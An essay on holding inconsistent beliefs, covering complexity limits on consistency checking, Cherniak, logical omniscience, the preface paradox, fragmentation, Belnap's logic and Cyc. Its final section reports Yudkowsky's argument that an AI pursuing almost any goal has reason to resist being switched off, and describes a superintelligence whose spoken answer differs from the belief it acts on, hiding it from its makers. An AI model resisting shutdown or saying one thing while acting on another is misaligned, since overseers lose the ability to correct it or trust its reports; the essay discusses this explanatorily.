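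In 1971 Stephen Cook proved, in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, that a fast method for recognising tautologies, the statements that are true on every line of their truth table, would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A fast method for checking consistency would do the same, because a set of beliefs is inconsistent exactly when the statement "at least one of these beliefs is false" is a tautology. Checking consistency is therefore "NP-complete", meaning that it is as hard as any problem in NP, and a fast general method for it would show that P and NP are the same class. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, a conjecture that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes as perhaps the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

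Truth tables cover only statements joined by words like "and", "not" and "if". First-order logic adds "every" and "some", which people use constantly. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved results which imply that no algorithm can decide, for every set of first-order statements, whether it is consistent. A proof that P equals NP would not change this. A computer can work through all possible proofs in order, and if the beliefs are inconsistent it will eventually derive a contradiction. But if they are consistent, the search may go on forever, and there is no general way to know when to stop.

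Computers can still find many contradictions in practice, even though these results rule out a general guarantee. Programs called SAT solvers assume that one statement is true, work out what else must then be true or false, and back up when they reach a clash. They can then skip every other combination that contains the same clash. Engineers use them to check chip designs involving hundreds of thousands of statements. If someone's beliefs are all plain facts, plain denials, or rules of the form "if these things are true, so is that", a computer can check them in time proportional to their total length.

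The results are also compatible with some people being consistent. An agent could be consistent by luck, or because it was so cautious about forming beliefs that it had few to check. But extreme caution would make it hard to act. Someone crossing a road, for example, has to form beliefs about the traffic without first testing them against everything else they think.

### Minimal rationality

Cherniak had already argued that perfect consistency can't be a condition for having a mind. His paper *Minimal Rationality* (1981), published five years before the book, asks how rational a creature must be for us to credit it with beliefs and desires. We credit creatures with these partly to predict what they will do. In the Sherlock Holmes story "A Scandal in Bohemia", Holmes wants to know where Irene Adler has hidden a photograph. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and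 Adler runs to save the photograph. Holmes can predict this because he knows roughly what she believes and wants, and he expects her to work out from this what to do.

If having beliefs required no rationality, so that people believed whatever they would say yes to, Adler could believe that the photograph was about to burn, want badly to keep it, and sit still. Holmes could learn all her beliefs and be able to predict only what she would say. If having beliefs instead required making every inference that seemed likely to serve one's desires, anyone who needed the answer to a hard mathematical question, and had beliefs that implied it, would have to infer it. No human can always do this, so no human would have any beliefs.

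The remaining possibility is that an agent must make some of these inferences but not necessarily all. This is Cherniak's standard of minimal rationality. It also requires an agent to remove some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arise in its beliefs.

The standard does exclude some creatures. If a man never drew conclusions like "the dam will break", even when his life depended on them, it would make little sense to say he believed the premises. Deducing "P and P" from P, then "P and P and P", and so on, would not be enough either, although every step is valid. Cherniak also requires an agent to avoid enough of the actions that make no sense given its beliefs, because even a creature that acted at random would sometimes do something sensible.

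This is a low standard, and Cherniak sets a higher one for reasoning well. A person should make all the inferences that are sound, feasible for them, and useful by their own standards. Suppose a mathematician has proved P and that P implies Q, but doesn't notice that Q follows, though she needs it for her next proof. She falls short of the higher standard but still counts as believing P. But Cherniak considers it rational to skip the vast majority of sound inferences, and irrational for someone like us even to try to be perfectly consistent, because there are usually better ways to spend the time.

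"Some" is vague, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what could guide the choice of any standard short of perfection. Cherniak answers that the creature's psychology can. People easily get from "if it rains, the dam will break" to "if the dam doesn't break, it isn't raining". They find it much harder to get from "there is someone such that, if he sings, everybody dances" to "if everybody sings, everybody dances", though the inference is equally valid. Missing the easy inference therefore counts more heavily against someone, especially if they have the relevant beliefs in mind together rather than stored apart in memory.

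Cherniak came to think that a rational agent could lack any particular inference, as long as it could make enough others. Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, replies that some logical abilities are necessary for every rational creature, so no correct account of its psychology could rank them as too difficult. Evnine's reply is plausible for modus ponens. If someone never moved from "if P then Q" and P to Q, it would be hard to say what believing "if P then Q" meant for them. But this shows at most that they lack beliefs of that form. They might store the same information as "either not P or Q" and reason from that.

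Economists often compare perfectly rational agents to the ideal gases of physics. Cherniak thinks a better comparison is phlogiston, the substance chemists once wrongly believed burning things gave off. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, applies to Cherniak's arguments a more general distinction between idealisations that only simplify quantities and can be reversed, and those that are irreversible. Leaving out friction seems reversible, but leaving out a reasoner's limits does not, because a reasoner with limits has to choose what to think about.

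### Awareness, impossible worlds and a dilemma

Logicians who model such an agent formally often start from Hintikka's possible worlds, where an agent knows every logical consequence of what she knows, and add something to prevent this. Halpern and Pucella compare several ways of doing so in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. In awareness logic, the agent has a list of statements she is aware of, and she knows only statements on it. If Zoe hears a hen in the yard, and her list includes "there is a hen" but not "there is a hen or a dog", she knows the first statement but not the second.

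A model with impossible worlds gets the same result by adding worlds that break the laws of logic. Each is little more than a list of statements that count as true there, so it can include "there is a hen" and omit "there is a hen or a dog". If Zoe hasn't ruled out such a world, she knows the first statement but not the second.

Both methods remove omniscience, but they also remove nearly every other constraint on what an agent knows. For any finite list of statements, even a contradictory one, there is a model in which the agent knows exactly the statements on the list. Zoe could know that there is a hen and a dog without knowing that there is a hen. Halpern and Pucella conclude that no axioms about knowledge hold in all these models. If we learn that Zoe knows one thing, we can infer nothing about what else she knows, so we can't predict what she will do.

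Requiring only the easy inferences does not solve the problem. Suppose that anyone who knows "P and Q" knows P, and that anyone who knows P and "if P then Q" knows Q. Long proofs consist of steps about as easy as these. If Zoe always knows whatever is one easy step from what she knows, she also knows whatever is two steps away, and by the same reasoning whatever is a million steps away. Anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would again know Fermat's Last Theorem.

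Halpern and Pucella show that even a much milder requirement, that the agent consider at least one genuinely possible world, guarantees that her knowledge is consistent, because everything she knows must be true together in that world. Cook's result shows how hard it is to check for that consistency.

Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, call the outcome of such repairs "typically all or nothing". Repairs that require enough inferences to make the agent rational leave her omniscient in too many ways, and those that require fewer leave her too irrational. They think the models need to measure how much reasoning a piece of knowledge takes, and give the example of chess and tic-tac-toe. Many adults know a strategy that never loses at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows one for chess. In Hintikka's model, everyone who knows the rules knows both. A model with an awareness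 list can include the tic-tac-toe strategy and omit the chess one, but it doesn't explain why people can learn only the first.

### A test by length of proof

Artemov and Kuznets propose a test for systems of epistemic logic. To pass the weak version, a system that implies "the agent knows F" must contain a proof of F whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of that statement. The strong version also requires a fast algorithm that constructs the proof from the statement.

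Standard epistemic logics almost certainly fail both tests. In these logics, "the agent knows F" is written KF, which is only one symbol longer than F. They imply that the agent knows every tautology, so if they passed the weak test, every tautology would have a proof of reasonable length. NP would then equal co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are fast to verify, and few theorists believe that it does. If these logics passed the strong test, P would equal NP.

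A system can pass if its statements about knowledge carry more information. One of Artemov and Kuznets's systems replaces "the agent knows F" with "the agent can know F in n steps" and counts the number n towards the length of the statement. Knowledge that takes a long proof then takes a long statement to describe, so the system passes the weak test if we measure proofs by their number of lines. Justification logic attaches a record to each known statement, showing which axioms support it and how they combine. A computer can rebuild the proof from that record, so justification logic passes the strong test. Artemov and Kuznets point out that stating Fermat's Last Theorem never helped anyone to know it, but the long formal record that the program Coq produced for the four-colour theorem contains enough information to check the proof.

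This is a good account of what was missing, but the test applies to systems for describing knowledge, and we can't use it to determine what a given agent knows. In the step-counting system, an agent can still learn every theorem eventually, and the system doesn't specify how many steps she can take today.

Solaki's *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* builds on Cherniak by specifying how much effort each rule of inference takes and how much each agent has available. In one example, Alice sees two cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. She knows that a card with an even number has a red back. One card shows an 8, so she can infer by modus ponens that its other side is red. The other card shows brown, so she can infer that its number isn't even, but this takes modus tollens (from "if P then Q" and not-Q to not-P), which people find harder. If the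 easier rule takes two units of effort, the harder one takes three, and she has four, then after the first inference she has too little left for the second.

This model avoids the dilemma because Alice is neither omniscient nor unable to reason. The mental effort it assigns to reasoning has to be measured in experiments on people, as Cherniak's account would predict. The model also requires only a little consistency, since Alice cannot entertain a world that contains both a statement and its denial but can entertain worlds with less obvious contradictions.

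### The preface paradox

A person's beliefs can be inconsistent even when there is time to check them. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) describes an author who could see the contradiction in her beliefs and still have good reason for each of them.

Suppose a historian has written a book that makes 300 claims. She has checked each one and is 99% confident in it. But readers have found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she says in the preface that this one must contain some too. Her 301 beliefs cannot all be true, because if all 300 claims are true, the preface is false. If her claims don't depend on one another, giving up any one of the 301 beliefs would remove the contradiction.

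She has good reason to believe, as she says in the preface, that the book contains errors. If each of its 300 claims independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that the book contains no errors is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and she should expect about three errors. If all the claims relied on the same document, so that they were either all true or all false, the probability of no errors would be 99%, and she would have no reason to apologise. Her record suggests that her mistakes are more scattered than that.

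We could accept that she is rational and inconsistent. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, takes one lesson of the case to be that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. The alternatives look worse. She could become consistent by suspending judgement on all 300 claims, but she would lose about 297 true beliefs to avoid about three false ones. Or she could stop believing that the book contains an error, although it is 95% likely to contain one.

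The drawback is that she can't always combine her beliefs. If she believed the conjunction of all 300 claims, she would believe something with a 5% chance of being true, and it would directly contradict her preface. Makinson concludes that the rule of conjunction is unreliable in such cases, though he partly defends it as a "lossy" rule. In the historian's case, the losses add up as more claims are combined. The conjunction of two claims is about 98% likely, that of five about 95%, and that of seventy less than 50%.

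This doesn't excuse every contradiction. Makinson proposes criteria for when someone may reasonably keep an inconsistent set of beliefs, and probability theory also helps to decide this. At least one belief in an inconsistent set must be false, so the beliefs' probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. Joe has three inconsistent beliefs about Wednesday evening, so at least one has a one in three or greater chance of being false, and he ought to find out which. In a set of 301 inconsistent beliefs, each could have only a 1 in 301 chance of being false.

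Another response is that the historian doesn't believe each claim outright, but only that each is very probable, which is consistent with expecting some errors. Jacquette, in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, also tries to remove the contradiction, by indexing the author's two claims differently. But Jacquette's author thinks it highly probable that everything in the book is true. Our historian shouldn't think that, since she gives it only a 5% chance.

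The problem with this response is that 99% confidence is usually enough for belief. The historian asserts her claims without hedging and relies on them when she writes her next book. If belief required a threshold high enough to make her 300 claims more likely than not to be all true, each would need a probability of about 99.8%. For 3,000 claims, it would be about 99.98%. A person has far more beliefs than that, so hardly anything would count as a belief, and the historian would be consistent mainly because she believed almost nothing.

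We could also ask only how confident the historian is, rather than what she believes. David Christensen argues in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) that logic constrains degrees of belief, through the laws of probability, and that rational outright beliefs need not be consistent or deductively closed. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits him with the most sophisticated versions yet of the arguments from the preface and from lotteries. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9% likely to lose, so a person might believe of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win.

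Both puzzles disappear if beliefs are treated as probabilities. The historian can consistently give 99% to each claim, 5% to all of them being true, and 95% to the preface's claim that the book contains an error. These probabilities also explain why she can safely combine a few claims but not all of them. But she still has to decide which claims to print, so it isn't clear that she can do without outright belief.

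Degrees of belief do not help with Cherniak's problem either. To obey the laws of probability, the historian would have to give every tautology a probability of 1, including those she could not feasibly recognise. Checking whether her probabilities obey these laws is also at least as hard as checking whether her beliefs are consistent. If she gave 138 statements a probability of 1 each, her probabilities would obey the laws only if all 138 statements could be true together.

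## Contradictory beliefs kept apart in one mind or one database

Nobody can check all their beliefs for contradictions, so most people probably hold some contradictory ones without knowing it. They can still manage everyday tasks, such as finding their way home. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the American philosopher David Lewis suggested how this is possible, using a mistake he had made about the layout of Princeton, where he taught.

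### Lewis's street and railway

Lewis used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs imply that the street and the railway are at least 50 degrees apart, so the three could not all be true.

Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and that he used different fragments in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent. The first implied that the railway ran east to west, and the second implied that the street ran north to south. Neither fragment contained all three beliefs, so Lewis never believed their conjunction and would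 not have concluded from it that Paris is in Peru.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines that Lewis would have pointed across Nassau Street if asked there which way was north, but along the track if asked on the train. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of such a mind to an atlas, whose owner navigates by one map at a time.

Lewis acted like someone with one sensible picture of Princeton when he was on foot and a different sensible picture when he was on the train. It would be simpler to describe him as having a single inconsistent map, but Egan objects that it is hard to say how anyone would act on such a map. Lewis didn't choose directions at random or study exotic geometries to get to the station.

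Fragmentation doesn't explain every case of inconsistent belief. The historian in the preface paradox considers all her claims together and still has good reason to keep them. Lewis was also inclined to think that each fragment contains everything it implies, which prevents explosion but leaves the believer logically omniscient within each fragment.

### A decision theory for a divided mind

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) turns Lewis's idea into a theory of how to choose. It begins with a problem for standard decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected value (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). In its example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson sees that Moriarty has left a note with the answer within reach.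 A theory of choice should obviously allow Watson to look at it. But the standard theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it treats Watson as already certain of the answer and looking at the note as wasted effort.

Watson's probabilities still need some logical constraints, because without them he could think it more likely to be sunny and windy than to be sunny. Elga and Rayo give one person a family of probability functions, one for each kind of choice. They list these in an "access table", which pairs each kind of choice with the information available for making it. The person should do whatever has the highest expected value according to the row for that kind of choice. If the table has only one row, this is the standard theory.

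An example from Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, shows how a fact can be available for one question and not for another. Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, whom he rarely sees. If he hears her name, he can say at once that she lives in flat 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he groans and can't remember. Suppose he may answer either question or pass, and that a right answer wins him £10 while a wrong one costs him £2. With some invented probabilities, his table might look like this:

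| Question | Chance that Jack's best answer is right | Expected gain from answering |
|---|---|---|
| Which flat does Beatrice Ogden live in? | 99% | £9.88 |
| Who lives in flat 23-H? | 5% | −£1.40 |

He should answer the first question and pass on the second, although the same fact would answer both. No single probability for "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" gives both results, because a high one would have him answer both questions and a low one would have him pass on both. Elga and Rayo compare his memory to a phone book. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which listed the same entries by number, because they could use them to find out whose number it was.

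Jack need not be logically omniscient within a row of the table, even though each row obeys the laws of probability. Elga and Rayo assign probabilities to sets of possible worlds and not directly to sentences, so within a row Jack can be uncertain about which worlds make a complicated sentence true, even if the sentence is a contradiction. They require only that a person who understands "and", "or" and "not" apply them correctly to the sentences they are thinking about. If Watson is thinking about both "it is sunny" and "it is windy", he must not give "it is sunny and windy" a higher probability than either. He need not see any connection between sentences he isn't thinking about.

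Moriarty tries to exploit this. For £5 he offers Watson a bet that pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

If Watson glances at the sentence and gives it a 10% chance of being true, the bet is worth £10 to him and he should take it. But if he stops to think, he can see that the first part, "(S and not W) or S", is true exactly when S is, and the last part, "(S and W) or W", is true exactly when W is. The middle part rules out having both, so the whole sentence is a contradiction and he should decline. At each step he attends to a few short phrases, and he can then use what he learns about them in every row of his table. The theory treats the decision to keep thinking as another choice with an expected value, so Watson should think for as long as he expects it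 to be worthwhile.

The theory also explains how great logicians can contradict themselves. Gottlob Frege understood every rule of the system he had invented for the foundations of arithmetic, but he did not see that it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. According to Elga and Rayo, each obvious step was available to Frege in some situation, but the steps were never all available in the same situation before Russell's letter.

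Even these local requirements may be too strict. Elga and Rayo credit the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci with the example of a poker player who knows that the next card has a 4/52 chance of being an ace, a 13/52 chance of being a heart and a 1/52 chance of being both. If "it's an ace" and "it's a heart" are on her mind, the theory requires her to give "it's an ace or a heart" a probability of exactly 16/52, but many sensible players would have to work that out.

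### Can fragments excuse any error?

Egan, who favours fragmentation, admits that without some limit on how finely we divide a person's beliefs, we could "explain" any behaviour. If a student gets 19 × 103 wrong on a Tuesday afternoon, we could posit a Tuesday-afternoon fragment of his beliefs in which the answer is 1959.

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that the explanations are empty even in the standard cases. He considers a man called Magellan, who has Lewis's problem with two streets in his own town. A fragmentationist will say that Magellan acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But Norby thinks an active fragment is just one that is guiding behaviour, so this amounts to saying that Magellan acts on a belief when he acts on it. Psychologists might discover what brings a belief to mind, such as a picture or the first letters of a word. In Norby's view, these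 discoveries would provide the whole explanation, and we could drop the fragments. He also doubts that fragments match any known divisions of memory, since a picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, even if both are in the same memory system.

Elga and Rayo reply that the rows of a good access table should be fine enough to account for as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. They make no claim about compartments in the brain, just as ordinary decision theory doesn't claim that people have numbers written in their heads.

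I think this is a good answer to the charge that fragments can excuse any error, because it separates Lewis from the student. Lewis's two rows cover any number of walks and train journeys, and they would have been proved wrong if he had pointed along Nassau Street when asked for north. The student's Tuesday fragment covers one mistake and predicts nothing else. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz proposed a similar test in 2004. He held that a person has fragmented beliefs about P only if some of their actions are best explained by their believing P and others by their not believing it, and the difference isn't due to a change of mind.

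Norby is still partly right, because an access table records when Jack can remember his neighbour's name but doesn't explain why. In a 2026 discussion of a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate, Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds but still calls it "a crude simplification".

### Do whales have hair?

There is little good evidence that one person can believe contradictory things at the same time, though philosophers have long assumed it. Psychologists once reported that people who believed Princess Diana was murdered were also more likely to believe that she had faked her death. Later work found that almost all of the correlation came from people who rejected both theories.

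In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo of Princeton looked for contradictions in general knowledge, where people have little reason to deceive themselves. They ran two studies and registered their predictions in advance. In the first, 500 American adults each answered one set of three related questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, then whether they are mammals, then whether every mammal has hair.

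Half of the design used this order, so people saw the question about whales' hair before anything reminded them of the relevant facts. The other half reversed it, so people had just been thinking about mammals and hair when they saw the question about whales. Everyone could answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set containing that answer as inconsistent.

When the order of the questions hid the connection, 20.5% of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% when the order revealed it. When the researchers showed people all three of their answers together, those who had contradicted themselves were much more likely to want to change one.

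Some of these people may have misunderstood a question instead of holding contradictory beliefs. For example, someone who takes a question about all ducks to be about kinds of duck can say that all ducks lay eggs and that male ducks don't. The second study, with 274 people, therefore compared sets like the one about whales with sets designed to mislead people in this way. With the whale-type sets, 21.9% of people were inconsistent. Of those people, 42% blamed their answers and 56% blamed their reading of the questions. With the duck-type sets, only 8% of the inconsistent people blamed their answers. Sommer and Lombrozo's strictest estimate, 8% of the sample, counts only people who contradicted themselves on a whale-type set, chose to revise, and blamed their answers.

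This figure is fairly high, since each person faced only one set of that type. If someone had an 8% chance of a real contradiction on each of thirty unrelated topics, they would have about a 92% chance of at least one. But the researchers chose questions likely to produce contradictions, so the rate may be lower on ordinary topics.

Sommer and Lombrozo think that people correct only the contradictions among beliefs that come to mind together. They reject the idea that people keep their beliefs consistent by checking all of them. As Cherniak had argued, a complete check is infeasible, and if people made one, it would be hard to explain why the order of three questions should matter so much. On this view, we should expect contradictions wherever people haven't compared the relevant beliefs, because consistency takes work.

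They also doubt that fragmentation explains their results. If fragments are divided by topic, three questions about whales and mammals should fall into the same one. If every statement has its own fragment, fragments explain nothing. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the mind has a compartment for each subject, but less of a problem for Elga and Rayo, whose table could have one row for being asked about whales out of the blue and another for being asked just after thinking about mammals. But that table would only describe the results, which the limits of memory explain.

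### Belnap's database

People are slow to draw conclusions, which partly protects them from their contradictions. A computer that searches its data for everything relevant may lack this protection. In 1977 the American logician Nuel Belnap considered a computer that answers questions by drawing inferences from information from several sources. The sources may disagree, and Belnap didn't want a disagreement about one subject to produce answers about another.

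His logic is paraconsistent, which means that a contradiction does not imply every statement. It replaces true and false with four values, which depend on the reports the computer has received. A statement is "true" if there are only reports for it, "false" if there are only reports against it, "both" if there are reports on both sides, and "neither" if there are no reports. "Both" means that somebody has given the computer bad information, not that the world is contradictory.

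The rules for combining statements, which Lewis also sets out, are the familiar ones applied to reports for and against separately:

- "Not P" has support if there is a report against P, and opposition if there is a report for P.
- "P and Q" has support if both parts do, and opposition if either part does.
- "P or Q" has support if either part does, and opposition if both parts do.

Let P be "the bridge is open", which the highways office reports and the police deny. Let Q be "the library owns a copy of *Hamlet*", which the librarian has denied.

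| Statement | Support | Opposition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Not P | Yes | Yes | Both |
| P or Q | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Q | No | Yes | False |

An inference is valid in this logic if its conclusion has support whenever all its premises do. The classical proof that a contradiction implies everything first infers "P or Q" from P, then uses "not P" to infer Q. The first step is still valid, but the second fails because, in the table, "P or Q" and "not P" both have support and Q has none. The second step normally works because ruling out P leaves only Q. Here the police report opposes P without cancelling the highways office's report, which is the only support for "P or Q".

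The disagreement about the bridge implies nothing about unrelated subjects, such as the library or Peru. The computer might have no reports about any simple statement unrelated to the bridge. Each such statement would then have the value "neither", and by the rules above, so would any statement built from them with "and", "or" and "not". The resulting statement would have no support even though P and "not P" both do, so it doesn't follow from them.

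Belnap's four values are enough only if the sources report statements simply as true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a server that collects information from several computers already using Belnap's logic. One computer may report that a statement is true only, while another reports that it is both true and false. The server could receive any combination of the four values, which gives sixteen possibilities.

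Lewis thought that people handle contradictions differently from Belnap's computer. The computer pools its reports, so it has support for "the bridge is open and it is not open", whereas Lewis never accepted the conjunction of his beliefs about Princeton. His account allows full classical logic within a fragment but doesn't allow even the harmless step of conjoining two beliefs from different fragments. Belnap's logic always allows that step, but it is weaker than classical logic on every subject, including those where all the sources agree.

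### Cyc and Minsky

Cyc, one of the longest-running projects in AI, came closer to Lewis's method. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give a computer common sense, and he and his colleagues entered everyday facts and rules by hand. At first they tried to keep the whole collection consistent, but as it grew, every new entry was liable to clash with an old one. Around 1990 they gave up on this and divided the collection into contexts called microtheories. Each context is supposed to be consistent, but one may contradict another. For example, vampires don't exist in the context for ordinary life, but one does in the context for Bram Stoker's *Dracula*. A context can also inherit facts from a more general one, so the *Dracula* context can include the fact that people need blood to live without anyone entering it again.

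Many of these contradictions disappear if we write the context into the statement. "There are no vampires" and "in the novel, Dracula is a vampire" are both true. Likewise, a table can be solid in an everyday context and mostly empty space in a physics context. Lewis's mistake was different because both of his maps were supposed to show the real Princeton. A system that keeps contexts apart needs a way to tell which differences are harmless, and the contexts alone don't provide one.

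In 1974, a decade before Cyc began, Minsky had suggested that consistency might not even be desirable in a developing intelligent system. He was criticizing attempts to build intelligence from logical axioms. In ordinary logic, adding an axiom can only add conclusions, so there is no direct way to teach a system which conclusions it shouldn't draw, though a learner constantly needs to be taught this. A child who has learned that birds fly, and then meets a penguin, should still expect most birds to fly. Minsky suspected that a system that had to be consistent at every stage would be too weak, because it could accept only rules that never failed.

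Physics offers some support for this. In *Are We Paraconsistent?*, Megill borrows the logician Graham Priest's example of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. Bohr held that an electron could orbit the nucleus without radiating energy, but he also relied on Maxwell's equations, which imply that an orbiting electron must radiate. Refusing to work with an inconsistent theory would have meant abandoning one that correctly predicted the light hydrogen gives off. Megill concludes that Bohr's reasoning must have been paraconsistent, since he didn't infer every statement from his theory, but Bohr could have reasoned classically and kept the conflicting assumptions apart, as Lewis did.

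I think Minsky was right that a developing mind shouldn't wait for consistency. Bohr was helped by his willingness to keep using his theory before anyone knew how to remove its contradiction, not by the contradiction itself. Physicists were right to keep looking for a replacement theory.

### The cost of tolerating contradictions

A system that tolerates contradictions has to give up some useful inferences. If you know that your keys are in the drawer or in your coat, and you find that they aren't in the drawer, you conclude that they're in your coat. Belnap's logic doesn't count this inference as valid, even if nobody has disagreed about the drawer. A computer could make the inference safely by first checking that it has no report placing the keys in the drawer, but it would have to withdraw the conclusion if such a report arrived later.

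Fragmentation can block any inference that needs facts from two fragments. Egan describes a friend whose television went off in a power cut and who then went upstairs to check his email on a desktop computer. The friend knew that the power was out and that computers need electricity. These beliefs were consistent, but he failed to put them together. Still, it would be impractical to use every belief in every decision, and it does no harm to forget the streets of Baltimore while driving in New Brunswick.

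Egan also thinks that separation can limit the damage from unreliably formed beliefs by stopping them from affecting everything else a person thinks. Someone with strong evidence for P may do better to believe P in some situations and suspend judgement in others than to believe not-P in all of them.

The greater danger is that nobody notices a contradiction that should lead to a change of mind. Belnap's logic helps here because the value "both" marks exactly where the sources disagree, so someone can go and look at the bridge. Fragmentation leaves contradictions unmarked, so they stay hidden until something brings the fragments together, as the second part of the whale experiment did.

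When two beliefs contradict each other, logic doesn't determine which one to give up, but it helps to know where each came from. *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* distinguishes AI systems that use four truth values from those that use the proof rules of relevance logic, a family of paraconsistent logics in which premises must bear on the conclusion. SNePS, a reasoning system that Stuart Shapiro and his colleagues developed, uses these proof rules to record which assumptions each conclusion depends on. If two conclusions conflict, it can look for the belief to give up among the assumptions behind them.

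Even then, removing one belief may not be enough. Lewis could have made his beliefs about Princeton consistent by giving up the one about Nassau Street, but he would then have concluded that both the street and the railway ran north to south. As he eventually realised, the two are parallel but run roughly northeast to southwest, so he had been wrong about both directions.

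## A superintelligence that believes 222 + 222 = 555

Lewis eventually noticed that his beliefs about Princeton contradicted one another. A much more capable mind would presumably notice such contradictions sooner, so it may seem that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, could not go on believing a wrong sum. Yudkowsky thinks this is nearly right and uses it to explain why people may be unable to correct such an AI.

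Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave this example in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He was discussing "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off even if its goals differ from theirs. Suppose a robot's goal is to bring you coffee. It can't do that once you have switched it off, so if it reasons well about its goal, it has a reason to stop you. Almost any other goal would give it the same reason. Training the robot to accept being switched off therefore means training an exception into its reasoning.

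Yudkowsky compares this to taking a system that has learned the general method of arithmetic through practice and making it say that 222 + 222 = 555, as a single exception. He thinks training might make the exception hold for problems like those the system practised on, but he expects it to break on new problems far outside them.

### How the error spreads

The system can already work out that 222 + 222 = 444. If it also accepts 555, a few lines of school arithmetic do the rest:

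1. 444 = 555. (Both are equal to 222 + 222.)
2. 0 = 111. (Subtract 444 from each side.)
3. 0 = 1. (Divide each side by 111.)
4. 0 = n, for any number n. (Multiply each side by n.)

If 222 + 222 = 555, then every number equals 0, so all numbers are equal. A mind that followed this reasoning could conclude that a bridge needs no steel, or that one pill is the same dose as a thousand.

This proof uses only the ordinary rules for calculating with equations, so rejecting an inference about "or", as Belnap's logic does, would not block it. A mind that wanted to keep its other sums correct would have to give up one of the rules for equations.

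It could reject line 3, which divides by 111, because line 2 makes 111 equal to 0 and dividing by 0 is not allowed. Without line 3, the mind can do arithmetic as if on a clock with 111 hours, where counting past 110 brings you back to 0. On that clock 222, 444 and 555 are all 0, so 222 + 222 = 555 is true and no contradiction follows. But a mind that counted everything this way could not tell 111 apples from none.

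The superintelligence could instead keep the ordinary numbers and treat 222 + 222 as the only exception to addition. The order of adding would then matter. A grocer with two crates of 222 apples and one loose apple would get 445 if she put the loose apple in a crate before adding, because 222 + 223 = 445. If she added the crates first, she would get 555 + 1 = 556.

### Keeping one false sum contained

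Yudkowsky doesn't think a superintelligence with such a belief is impossible. In a September 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about which kinds of AI people could safely build, he said that very little is impossible according to his model of intelligence. Someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work in practice, could, he said, "write a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5". This is a harder case than 222 + 222 = 555, because 4 = 5 gives 0 = 1 in a single subtraction. Clock arithmetic would not help, because the clock would have only one hour.

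The two remarks are compatible. The textbook's owner would understand how the mind works and could design it around the error. Someone training an AI today adjusts it until it gives the right answers, without knowing how it gets them, and this training tends to produce related abilities together. Yudkowsky told Ngo that nobody could make a system very good at driving red cars without the basic ability to drive blue ones. Likewise, training that teaches a system to add 221 and 223 will normally teach it to add 222 and 222.

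One reader of the conversation found the textbook's superintelligence horrifying and tried to work out what it would be like. With some additions from other readers, the requirements are roughly these:

- It must never rely on the false sum in a calculation, and must reach the right total by another route. For example, it could multiply both numbers by 4, add 888 and 888 to get 1776, and divide by 4 to get 444.
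- It must either fail to notice these detours, or notice them and accept some false justification for them.
- It must not change its mind when others point out the error.
- It needs something to shield the belief from its usual habit of learning from evidence, and the shield has to protect itself too.

The reader thought that the false justification would need other false beliefs to support it, which would connect the error to everything else the mind believed. This follows only if the mind demands a reason for everything it does. People take many mental detours without asking why, and a designer could leave out the tendency to ask about this one. The Tortoise shows that a mind can fail to draw a conclusion even when no false belief stops it. But a superintelligence would do a lot of mathematics and might well study its own workings, so the designer would have to block every line of thought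 that led back to the sum.

If the designer managed this, the mind would spend slightly longer on some calculations but would otherwise reach its goals as well as before. A contained error is therefore compatible with great intelligence as Legg and Hutter measure it.

Other readers doubted that the mind would believe the falsehood. Addition is so useful that, even if the makers spoiled the mind's use of "+", it would probably invent another operation that gives 444 and use that for practical purposes. It might treat "What is 222 + 222?" as a question to which people want a memorised reply. It would then answer 555, but order 444 tiles for a floor that needed two lots of 222. Judged by its actions, this mind believes that the sum is 444. Its makers would have changed only what it says about the sum, and they could not find this out just by asking it.

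### False facts in language models

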